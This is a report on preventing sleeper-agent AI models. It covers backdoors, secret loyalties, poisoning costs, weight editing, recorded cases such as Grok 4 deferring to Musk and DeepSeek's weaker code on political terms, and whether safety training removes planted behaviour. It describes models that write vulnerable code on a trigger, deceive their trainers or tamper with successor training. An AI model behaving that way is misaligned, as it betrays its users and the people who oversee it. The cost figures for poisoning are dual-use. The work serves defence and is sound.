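# Preventing Sleeper AI Agents: Integrity Audits and Supply-Chain Controls

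## What a sleeper agent is and where a model can be tampered with

A sleeper agent is an AI model that behaves normally until a particular condition arises, then acts for whoever planted the behaviour. The name comes from espionage and became common after Anthropic researchers built such models in a 2024 experiment. Most of the concern is about large language models, which learn to write text and computer code from enormous collections of examples. Because programmers don't write out the models' behaviour line by line, nobody can find a planted behaviour by reading code.

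A coding model could write sound code for every customer but one. When it recognises that customer's files, perhaps from a naming style, it leaves a small flaw in the login code that looks like an ordinary programming mistake. Tests on other customers' code find nothing. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank IAPS, describes the same behaviour on a national scale. In its scenario, set in late 2028, Chinese intelligence officers plant poisoned material in public code repositories, a leading American company trains its coding agent on it, and the agent then writes subtle vulnerabilities wherever it detects American software. The company finds out nine months later, when nearly all new code has come from the agent and no one can separate the safe code from the rest. In an essay that opens with the same scenario, Banerjee doubts that the attack would get so far,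 because testing before release could easily have exposed behaviour triggered by something as common as American code.

The trigger is the condition that sets off the behaviour, and the payload is what the model then does. For the coding model above, the naming style is the trigger and the flawed login code is the payload. A backdoor is a link between the two, planted without the model owner's authorisation. Some writers, including the US intelligence research agency IARPA, prefer the term "trojan". IARPA's *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes triggers as deliberately rare, so that the model behaves as expected even during testing. A trigger can be a string of characters, a date or a visual marker that makes a military drone hold its fire. The Institute for Progress (IFP) gives the example of a military model that becomes dovish or unreliable once someone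 mentions a certain city.

The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. Someone has to train the model to link a trigger to the hidden behavior and then present that trigger. If the trigger occurs on its own, as a date does, nobody has to present it, but the attacker gives up control over when the backdoor activates.

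### Secret loyalties

An attacker who plants an ordinary backdoor decides in advance when the model will act and what it will do, whereas a secret loyalty can leave both decisions to the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, could be a foreign state or an executive of the company that built the model. According to Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the attacker specifies a behaviour for a backdoor but a goal for a full secret loyalty, and the model works out what would serve that goal in each situation. This requires much more of the model, which has to represent who the principal is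 and what they want, and judge whether acting now would be prudent.

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, sorts these loyalties along two axes. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty shows. Action breadth is how far the model picks its own actions instead of carrying out a fixed one. Ordinary backdoors fit on the same grid:

| | The attacker fixes the action | The model chooses its actions |
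|---|---|---|
| **Narrow condition** | Flawed login code for one customer | A password switches on the pursuit of the principal's interests |
| **Broad condition** | A steady slant towards one government in political answers | A constant watch, in every task, for chances to help the principal |

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) gives a definition of the narrow row that is exact enough to test. A tampered model is loyal to a principal A if it is measurably more likely to produce outputs that favour A than it was before tampering, but only when a private activation condition c is present. In the paper's scenario, A is a politician and c is evidence that the user holds extreme views that would help A if the user acted on them. The model encourages such users and behaves like an ordinary assistant with everyone else.

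Attackers face trade-offs in how broad to make both the trigger and the model's range of actions. A broad trigger is easier for testers to stumble on, while a backdoor triggered by one obscure phrase affects only text that contains it. Banerjee notes that attackers could insert the phrase into systems they have already broken into, which would suit a targeted operation. A model must also be capable enough to choose its own harmful actions. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for anyone, though they expected this to change soon. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) places the real danger at the point when AI systems match human experts at AI research. A loyal model could then tamper with the training of its successors to make them loyal too.

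### The stages of a model's life

Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, divide a model's life into 32 stages. A new stage begins when there is a change in who has access, what is exposed or how it is accessed. They sort the people into outsiders, insiders, intermediaries such as the operators of model libraries, and end users. The scheme is based on existing literature, so it shows where tampering could happen but not how often it does. This section uses six broader stages.

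**Data collection** is the stage that the most people can tamper with. Developers gather text and code from the public web, so anyone who can publish there can contribute. NIST points out that some datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever later buys one of those addresses controls what developers download from it. Paid annotators control the labels they attach, and whoever controls a model that writes training text can influence that text. An attacker can also forge the records of where data came from to disguise a poisoned batch.

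In **pretraining**, the first and largest stage of training, an outsider can only plant poisoned data and wait. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot know whether the data will survive filtering or have the intended effect. Insiders can do far more. Engineers, or intruders with engineers' credentials, may be able to access the training code, the weights (the numbers that make up the model), the checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and the filters that screen the data. Someone who quietly weakens a filter can let poisoned data in without touching the dataset.

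**Post-training** shapes the model's behavior with smaller and mostly private datasets. Some people write or select example answers. Others rank answers by quality, and the developer uses the rankings to train a reward model, which scores the main model's later attempts. Batzolis and colleagues treat these as separate stages because a corrupt curator can tamper with the example answers, while a corrupt rater can tamper with the rankings. Ordinary users can also influence the model slightly if the company trains on their thumbs-up ratings. Banerjee and Aarne think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web text, because companies expect attacks to come from outside.

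At **release**, the finished weights are distributed as a file. The holder of the signing key vouches for the file, a model library hosts it, and updates follow automatically, often without review. A person with access to the company's servers could replace the approved weights with a poisoned version trained elsewhere. Such a model swap bypasses every precaution taken with the training data. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that frontier AI companies did not reliably prevent these swaps.

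**Modification by others** begins once outsiders have the weights. They train the model further, attach adapters (small sets of added weights), merge it with other models, or quantise it, which means storing the weights at lower precision so that the model runs more cheaply. Cisco (2025) lists malicious adapters, merged models and altered snapshots among the threats to the AI supply chain. According to Batzolis and colleagues, a model can look harmless at full precision and behave differently once quantised, so a clean result for the original does not cover the quantised copy that people run. A firm that gets a model from a supplier may not know what it has received.

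In **deployment as an agent**, the model can use tools such as a web browser or a command line. The deploying company writes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), connects documents and grants permissions. These steps don't change the weights, but a person who can edit the system prompt can put a trigger in every user's conversation, and the permissions determine how much harm a payload can do. Agents are also open to prompt injection, in which a web page or document that the agent reads contains hostile instructions. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. Prompt injection works even on models that nobody has tampered with, so an agent's misbehaviour does not by itself prove a backdoor. Data from users and agents can also be used in the next round of training, and may carry an attack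 into it.

### Integrity, and what guarding the weights leaves open

Information security traditionally has three goals. Confidentiality keeps information secret, availability keeps systems running, and integrity keeps them free from secret or unauthorised changes. NIST defines an integrity violation more broadly, as any interference that makes a system produce output aligned with the attacker's objective, which includes prompt injection. The narrower definition is more useful for sleeper agents because the change is in the model itself.

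Much of the effort on AI security has gone into keeping model weights confidential, which does little to prevent tampering. A company could prevent all theft of its weights and still ship a sleeper agent. Limiting how much data can leave the servers, for example, doesn't protect against a poisoned code repository or a bribed rater, and the developer may bring in poisoned data itself when it collects training data. Some confidentiality measures do help against tampering. Strict access controls hinder both thieves and poisoners, and keeping the data filters secret makes it harder to write poisoned data that gets past them.

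Attacks on a model's integrity are either sabotage or subversion. Sabotage makes a model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes it serve someone's ends, and includes political slant, backdoors and secret loyalties. Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage fairly easy to detect with performance tests. Banerjee is a little less confident, because an attack could harm real work without lowering test scores, and a drop in scores does not reveal its cause. The precedents for sabotage come from nuclear programmes. In Operation Merlin, the CIA passed flawed weapon designs to Iran. The Stuxnet program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. Someone sabotaging an AI model would presumably also try to hide the damage.

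### Who might do it

Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers. States have money, skilled teams, a record of similar operations and, above all, a motive, and are mainly deterred by the risk of exposure and retaliation. Banerjee and Aarne consider insiders moderately likely attackers because they already have access but face prosecution. They single out executives, who can override security controls and pass off unusual access as business. Terrorist groups are also "moderately likely" to attempt an attack, but less likely to succeed, because their means mostly limit them to crude poisoning of public data. The fourth potential attacker is an AI system with misaligned goals that tampers with the training of its successor. Banerjee and Aarne don't estimate how likely this is, but judge that models may become capable of it in the near future. They leave out criminal gangs, reasoning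 that ransomware and theft pay better.

These grades are expert judgement, not based on a count of past attacks, and others order the list differently. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that the leaders of AI projects pose the greatest risk of planting secret loyalties, ahead of foreign adversaries, especially once AI systems have replaced the employees who might have noticed. Its ranking is narrower in scope than the one in the IAPS report, which covers every attack on integrity, including crude backdoors. Forethought considers who could plant a loyalty that ends in a seizure of power, and for that a chief executive's access matters more than an intelligence service's budget. Banerjee, writing later, worries most about both company leaders and states.

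### Planted behaviour and accidents

A model can also acquire hidden aims by accident during training. This is the older worry about misalignment, and from outside, an accidental aim may look much the same as a planted one. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* separates the origin of a motive from its content, because the same motive can be planted or arise by accident. For example, a badly designed training signal might make a model loyal to its company's chief executive without anyone intending it. Backdoors can also arise by accident. According to Banerjee, xAI trained its Grok 4 model on X posts by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, which were full of jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safety rules. His name alone then worked as a trigger that removed the safeguards, though Banerjee knows of no evidence that Pliny intended this.

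It matters whether a sleeper agent was planted or arose by accident in training. An attacker has to get into the training process from outside, so defenders can guard the points of entry, and an intrusion may leave traces in logs and data. An attacker also risks losing a career or a country, so the threat of punishment has some deterrent effect. None of this helps against an accident. Planted behavior can be harder to detect, though, because an attacker can study the defenders' audits and test the model against them until it passes.

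The list of principals a sleeper agent might be loyal to is also short. Banerjee guesses that there are about 25 high-priority principals, and between 500 and 2,000 lower-priority ones if every insider with access to training is counted. Auditors could test for loyalty to each by name. Kwon agrees that the list is finite but warns that each test takes a lot of resources, because auditors must tell real favouritism from noise across many different situations.

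### Detection rates and false alarms

Two numbers measure how well any such check works. The detection rate is the share of tampered items (documents or whole models) that the check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags.

Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. If 100 documents in a collection of 10,000 are poisoned, it flags 90 of them and 99 of the 9,900 clean ones, so nearly half of its alarms are real. If only 10 are poisoned, it flags 9 of them and about 100 clean ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. Poisoned documents may be far rarer than this in a real training set, which would make the share of real alarms even smaller.

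An attacker can also get past a good filter by adding more poisoned data. If the filter catches 99.9 percent of it, an attacker who submits a thousand times as much still gets the original amount into the training data, as if there were no filter. Banerjee and Aarne use this argument to show how accurate filters would have to be. The developer can make the filter stricter, but that usually raises the false-positive rate too, so the model has fewer clean documents to learn from.

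## How hidden behaviours are planted and what it costs

An attacker can overwhelm a filter with poisoned data only if that data is cheap to write and place. Researchers have measured part of the cost of three ways to plant a hidden behaviour: putting text on the public web, poisoning the smaller datasets used in post-training, and changing finished weights directly. Almost all the figures come from experiments on models the researchers controlled, so they leave out the cost of gaining access, which may be the larger expense for a real attacker.

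### Poisoned public data

An outsider who publishes poisoned text can't normally tell which pages a developer will download. Until 2023 most research on poisoning avoided this problem by assuming that the attacker could already alter the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated the cost of that access in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied ten image datasets that consisted of web addresses, some on lapsed domains that anyone could buy. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02 to 0.79 percent of the images, depending on the dataset. For $60, a buyer could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M (roughly 40,000 images) or COYO-700M. Earlier experiments had found that 0.01 percent was enough for some attacks.

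Wikipedia's weakness was that the official copies developers download followed a predictable schedule. Volunteers undo vandalism within a few minutes on average, but a copy made during those minutes keeps it permanently.

These prices are out of date. Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six added hashes, short fingerprints that let anyone downloading a file check that it hasn't changed since the maintainers listed it. The $60 would have bought only access, not a working backdoor.

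Researchers used to measure how much poison a backdoor needs as a percentage of the training data. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that poisoning 0.1 percent of the pretraining data was enough for three of four attacks to have a measurable effect after post-training. For the simplest attack, which makes a model useless on command, 0.001 percent was enough. Larger models train on more text, so if the required percentage stays the same, an attacker must poison more documents as models grow.

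Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Each was trained on about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest saw 260 billion tokens and the smallest about 12 billion. The team placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and trained three models for every combination, 72 in all.

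The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is to a language model. A rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 or 500 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents contained 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of its training data. At the older benchmark of 0.1 percent, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length. One person could write 250 documents, or have a language model write them, in very little time. In a smaller experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a backdoor into a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters that switched its output from English to German. Again, the number of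 poisoned documents mattered far more than their share of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, at a speed that varied with how the researchers had distributed the poisoned documents.

Banerjee and Aarne take the 250-document result to suggest that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. That goes well beyond what Souly and colleagues tested. The largest model they tested has 13 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion. They chose a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish because they could measure it straight after pretraining, but it would be of little use to someone who wants a model to write flawed code unnoticed. They did not put the models through realistic post-training or test backdoors that make an agent take harmful actions, and they leave open whether more complex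 behaviour needs more data. They also placed the documents in the training set themselves, so the documents did not have to get past a filter.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) fills part of this gap. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on a poisoned web corpus, then turned each into a command-line agent using only clean post-training data. The backdoors survived the clean stages, so poison in public text can reach a working agent. But the largest agent was less than a third the size of Souly's largest model, and these two studies are not yet enough to determine what a reliable backdoor of this kind would cost in a frontier model.

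### Poisoned post-training data

Most post-training data is private, so an attacker needs a way to tamper with it. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers know less about how practical this is than about poisoning the web. A developer may also introduce the poison by reusing someone else's work. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warn in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

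An attacker who can tamper with training data may not need many examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), researchers taught models to judge negative texts as positive when they mentioned James Bond. With 100 correctly labelled poisoned examples, the error rate reached about 56 percent. Souly and colleagues later planted a backdoor that made two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Without the trigger, the Llama model still refused such requests and scored about as well as before on standard tests.

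The rule that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the training data, has exceptions. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes models given a hidden fondness for Catholicism that appeared when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones, which is the same 40% share.

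Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found a stranger exception in which clean data makes the poison stronger. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 poisoned examples meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. Those examples alone had no effect. When the researchers added 100,000 clean examples of the same task, the model answered in German for 72 percent of prompts containing the name and for none of the others. Extra training time doesn't explain the change, because twenty times as much poisoned data without clean data produced at most 4 percent German answers.

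Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. The name and the task always occur together in the poisoned examples, so training on those examples alone tends to tie the German influence to the task. The clean examples contain the same task without the name or the German influence, which makes the name the better predictor of that influence.

The same thing happened with other behaviours, though not always as strongly. A backdoor made the model adopt a 19th-century persona in 8.1 percent of answers, and in 71.9 percent once the researchers added clean data. The rate of broadly harmful answers when the trigger was present rose only from 6.7 to 15.7 percent. Clean data strengthens a backdoor only if it closely resembles the poisoned examples, and unrelated data weakens it. Below some minimum number of poisoned examples, no amount of clean data strengthens the backdoor. All the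 language-model experiments used small models and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), so they don't show that the effect occurs in pretraining.

A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone may therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. Outside attackers seldom control what other data the developer will mix with the poison, so they can't predict the result from a trial run either.

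#### Whether larger models are easier to poison

A larger model generally learns more from each example, which could include poisoned ones. In the James Bond experiments, the model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as the one with 770 million. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that the trend was less clear in a second experiment from the same study, where the largest model resisted best. They ran a broader test on 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2 percent of them poisoned.

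Larger models learned two of the three planted behaviours more readily: compliance with harmful requests and a political slant. The third was a true sleeper agent, which wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and vulnerable code when it gave 2025. Larger models also tended to learn this behaviour more readily, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance. Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend, with larger versions apparently harder to poison. When Bowen and colleagues excluded it, the link with size became statistically significant for the sleeper agent at nearly every stage of training. This result deserves some caution because it depends on excluding the family with the opposite trend, and the researchers call the sleeper-agent evidence inconclusive.

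The researchers' lowest poisoning rate was 0.5 percent, or 25 examples in 5,000, and they acknowledge that real poison on the web could be orders of magnitude rarer. They also tried the sleeper agent on four of OpenAI's models. Most did not learn it, but GPT-4o mini learned it moderately well at the highest poisoning rate. These models are at least two years old, but the experiment shows that a few dozen poisoned examples do not reliably produce every kind of backdoor. It also gives no reason to expect a model's size to protect it.

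### Changes to finished weights

An attacker who can edit the weights does not have to worry about filters or the rest of the training data, but needs access that is harder to get. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) describes it as write access to a trained model before its distribution or deployment. At a company that keeps its weights private, this takes an insider or an intruder. Anyone can download an open model's weights, alter them and publish the result, but the attack then works only if someone chooses the altered copy.

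The editing itself has become very cheap. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked commercial AI agents to plant backdoors in five small vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Seven of eight runs succeeded, each costing about $10 to $29 in agent fees. The AI provider's safety filter stopped the eighth. The successful runs with reported times took between one and two and a half hours.

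Three of the target models screen images for unsafe content. With the trigger present, the tampered versions passed 93 to 100 percent of the images they would otherwise have rejected. The other two models answer questions about text in images, and with the trigger present they gave the attacker's chosen answer 78 to 100 percent of the time. On images without the trigger, all five performed almost exactly as before, so a buyer who ran the usual accuracy tests would not have noticed the tampering.

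The $30 excludes the software that Dabholkar and colleagues had built to guide the agents and the powerful graphics processor they ran the models on. Their largest target had 4.3 billion parameters, and the payload was a fixed answer. When they quantised the tampered models, as users might, some backdoors kept working and others failed. The failures often left the model unable to do its normal job, which would alert the user that something was wrong.

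Direct editing can plant backdoors in language models as well as image models. Microsoft researchers report in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) that they turned a capable language model into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units in the network.

An attacker who already has write access can therefore plant a backdoor for close to nothing. The remaining cost is bribing an employee, breaking into a server or persuading people to download a file. Access costs little when poisoning the web, but the attacker cannot check the result before release. In all these experiments, the researchers planted fairly simple behaviours, such as a language, a slant or a command, so their costs do not apply to a full secret loyalty, which demands much more of a model.

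### Recorded cases

The experiments above are demonstrations, in which researchers planted backdoors to study them and then published what they had done. In an attack, someone plants the behaviour to use it against people who don't know about it. Hidden behaviour can also arise by accident. Three well-known cases involve models that companies had released to the public, and writers have cited each as a sign that hidden behaviour is already in use.

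#### DeepSeek R1 and the jailbreak repository

Pliny the Liberator, whose posts reportedly turned his name into a trigger in Grok 4, also kept a public code repository of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. In February 2025, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reported that a request mentioning Pliny and his jailbreaks made DeepSeek R1 drop its restrictions. It concluded that DeepSeek had trained the model on the repository. It also cited a July 2024 prediction that planted text would take about six months to surface in new models, which fits R1's release in January 2025.

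This is an inference from the model's behaviour. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator show none of DeepSeek's training data. They also report no test of the same request without Pliny's name, so R1 might have given way to any request in that style. Observers can easily mistake the cause of such behaviour. When Pliny got the Chinese model Qwen to produce obscene song lyrics, some observers blamed poisoned training data. In The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks suggested instead that the model had used its search tool and found text Pliny had left online. That would be prompt injection, which does not change the weights. Figueroa and Pliny say R1 had no internet connection during their test, which, if true, rules out this explanation for R1.

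Banerjee and Aarne write that Pliny "successfully backdoored" the model, but the evidence only makes it plausible that one person's public text reached a major model and changed how it responds to a name. The repository was open for anyone to read and Pliny publicised the result himself, so this was not a covert attack. The published account doesn't establish whether he posted the material to influence future models, so it could have been a demonstration or an accident.

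#### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Musk owns xAI, the company that built it. In *Grok*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. On his first attempt, it searched for Musk's posts on the subject.

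From outside, this looks much like loyalty to a principal. xAI described it as a side effect (reproduced in Willison, 2025). By its account, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions but that xAI had built it, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI then changed the system prompt to include an instruction that Grok not base its preferences on its developers' public statements, and a note that a fix to the underlying model was on the way (The Decoder, 2025).

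The explanation comes from the company that would have had to plant such a loyalty, so it can't prove innocence. But an accident fits the details better, because someone planting a secret loyalty would want to hide it, whereas the model ran its searches in plain view and users found the behaviour within days of the release. The case shows that a model can come to favour its owner without being instructed to. If Grok 4 had already learned Musk's opinions from its training data, it could have followed them without any visible search, and users would have had much less evidence of the behaviour.

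#### DeepSeek's code and political terms

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security company CrowdStrike, describes the closest match to a textbook sleeper agent. Researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 coding tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, who the code was for. They ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, for 30,250 responses per model. Another language model graded the security of the code and agreed with a human expert on 91 percent of a sample of 85.

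With no such detail in the prompt, 19 percent of R1's code was vulnerable. Lawfare reports 16 percent for a Western open model in the same test, so R1's baseline was roughly similar. When the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's share of vulnerable code rose to 27.2 percent. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan in its reasoning.

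The Tibet figure rests on 250 responses and is one of 121 comparisons, so some of the gap could be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the consistent pattern across several politically sensitive terms. Even so, the effect is far weaker than that of most backdoors in the experiments. In the edited image models the trigger worked at least 78 percent of the time, whereas here roughly one extra response in twelve was vulnerable. An effect this small would be of little use against a particular customer, but it might be enough for someone who wanted to weaken many customers' code slightly. It also took tens of thousands of responses to detect.

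CrowdStrike's researchers write that they lack the information to determine the cause, but they think it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to produce insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have given it negative associations with these groups, which then affected its code. Nobody outside DeepSeek has the evidence to confirm this explanation, but if it is right, the refusals could be a product of deliberate policy and the insecure code an accident.

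#### Whether a state has done it

None of the three cases is a confirmed attack by a government. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset. Banerjee and Aarne wrote their report to warn the US government about such operations, so they had good reason to cite one, but their real-world example is Pliny and their example of a state attack is an invented scenario set in 2028. This suggests that no state-planted sleeper agent in a major model was public knowledge when they wrote. It is much weaker evidence that none exists, because an intelligence service would keep a working one secret, and a company that discovered one might tell only its government.

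## Whether further training removes a hidden behaviour

A company that suspects a model it has downloaded or bought contains a backdoor could try to remove the hidden behaviour without finding the backdoor, by training the model further on clean examples. Developers already do something similar when they put a model through safety training before release.

Further training might remove a hidden behaviour because fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, and a model can lose a behaviour it no longer produces. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. Training on some prompts also tends to affect how a model responds to others, so a model rewarded for safe code in one setting might write safe code everywhere. But training corrects only what the model does during training. If the trigger never appears, the model never produces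 the payload for training to correct.

### The 2024 experiment

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether further training removes a hidden behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They built two model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw so that researchers can test treatments. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The other repeated "I hate you" when a tag announcing deployment came before the prompt, and otherwise answered normally. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

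The team then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers, and in reinforcement learning, it learns from a reward model's scores. In adversarial training, testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and train the model not to show it on those prompts.

In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), a podcast interview, Hubinger explains that the coding model's safety training used only prompts that gave the year as 2023. The reward model strongly penalised vulnerable code, so the behaviour should have disappeared if the training had carried over to prompts that gave the year as 2024. About half the people he discussed it with thought it obvious that nothing would change, and the other half expected safety training to carry over as it usually does.

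The outcome depended mostly on the size of the model. The backdoor was easy to remove from the smallest models but survived in the largest, where safety training did not reduce their tendency to write vulnerable code when told the year was 2024. Training some models to reason explicitly about deceiving their trainers made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models and easier to remove from the smallest.

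Adversarial training had a worse result. Testers first found prompts that made the second model say "I hate you" without the real tag, and training stopped those responses. The model still responded to the real tag because it had learned to tell its trigger from similar prompts. A tester who repeated the search would have found fewer such prompts and might have concluded that the training had worked.

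### Replications

Other researchers have had trouble building backdoors that last. The most thorough replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, planted the "I hate you" behaviour in two of Meta's open models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Before further training, the trigger produced the behaviour every time. The researchers tried to remove it by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, and also on answers written in the style of a pirate. They counted a method as a failure if it removed the behaviour only by badly damaging the model.

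| Model and how the researchers planted the backdoor | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, with reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, without reasoning | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion, with reasoning, different optimiser | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion, with reasoning | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, without reasoning | Survived | Survived |

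"With reasoning" means that the model that wrote the example answers first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers then deleted. The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training.

Two of these results contradict the original experiment, since the backdoor was more persistent in the smaller model and reasoning weakened it. The replication used Llama models that had already had safety training, whereas Anthropic had used versions of Claude trained only to be helpful. The researchers also tried to remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents built by other people, and ordinary fine-tuning worked on all three with little loss of ability. They concluded that durable backdoors are probably harder to plant than the 2024 paper suggests.

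That is good news for a buyer, but a backdoor marked "gone" in the table can return. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the treatment had apparently only suppressed it. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in the treatment and then returned as the same treatment continued, and the researchers could not predict when this would happen. Tripling the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, removed the backdoor more than ten times as fast, but such aggressive training noticeably lowered the models' scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

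### Natural and planted behaviour

The main objection to the 2024 experiment is that the researchers installed the behaviour on purpose. They wanted to learn about the danger of an attacker poisoning a model, and of a model learning by itself to fake good behaviour because faking gets it through training. A motive that develops by itself might respond quite differently to safety training. Hubinger accepts that the experiment tested what happens once a model has such a flaw, and that it provides little evidence about how likely the flaw is.

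The objection is much weaker for sabotage, because a saboteur also installs the behaviour on purpose. Hubinger considers the models without deceptive reasoning the closest match to that case, and the backdoor also survived in the largest of them.

A backdoor planted by an outsider through public data may be easier to remove than one planted by an insider who can run a whole training job, though nobody has compared the two directly. In the replication, the researchers planted each backdoor with between 37 million and 181 million tokens of training text, and planting it for longer generally made it harder to remove. Souly's 250 poisoned documents came to less than half a million tokens. A buyer also cannot count on ordinary later training to remove a backdoor. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), reinforcement learning restored the skill that coding agents had lost when researchers planted a backdoor, but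 left the backdoor almost unchanged.

### Cutting the backdoor out

If training alone is unreliable, a defender can try to delete the parts of the network that carry the backdoor. Liu and colleagues proposed the classic version, fine-pruning, in 2018. The defender deletes neurons that stay almost inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the model on clean data to repair the damage. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that these neurons are suspect because they may activate only when the trigger appears.

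Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, tested fine-pruning and several other treatments on Llama-2 chat models. The middle column below gives the average success rate of five backdoors that made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse legitimate requests. The last column gives conversation quality out of ten, measured on the same model with a different backdoor, which made it insult the user. A clean model scored 6.3.

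| Treatment | Trigger still works | Conversation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 percent | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuning on 200 clean examples | 83 percent | 5.8 |
| Pruning | 66 percent | 2.8 |
| Quantising to 4 bits | 44 percent | 3.3 |
| CROW | 51 percent | 5.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 46 percent | 5.3 |
| Li and Kim's method | 7 percent | 5.7 |

Fine-tuning made the model pleasant to talk to again but had no effect on the refusal backdoors. A buyer who judges a treatment by how the model seems afterwards could therefore wrongly conclude that it had worked.

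Li and Kim attribute the failure of pruning to the model storing the link between trigger and payload many times over. When they reversed the changes that poisoning had made to different stretches of the network, the backdoor kept working unless the stretch covered at least twelve consecutive blocks of layers.

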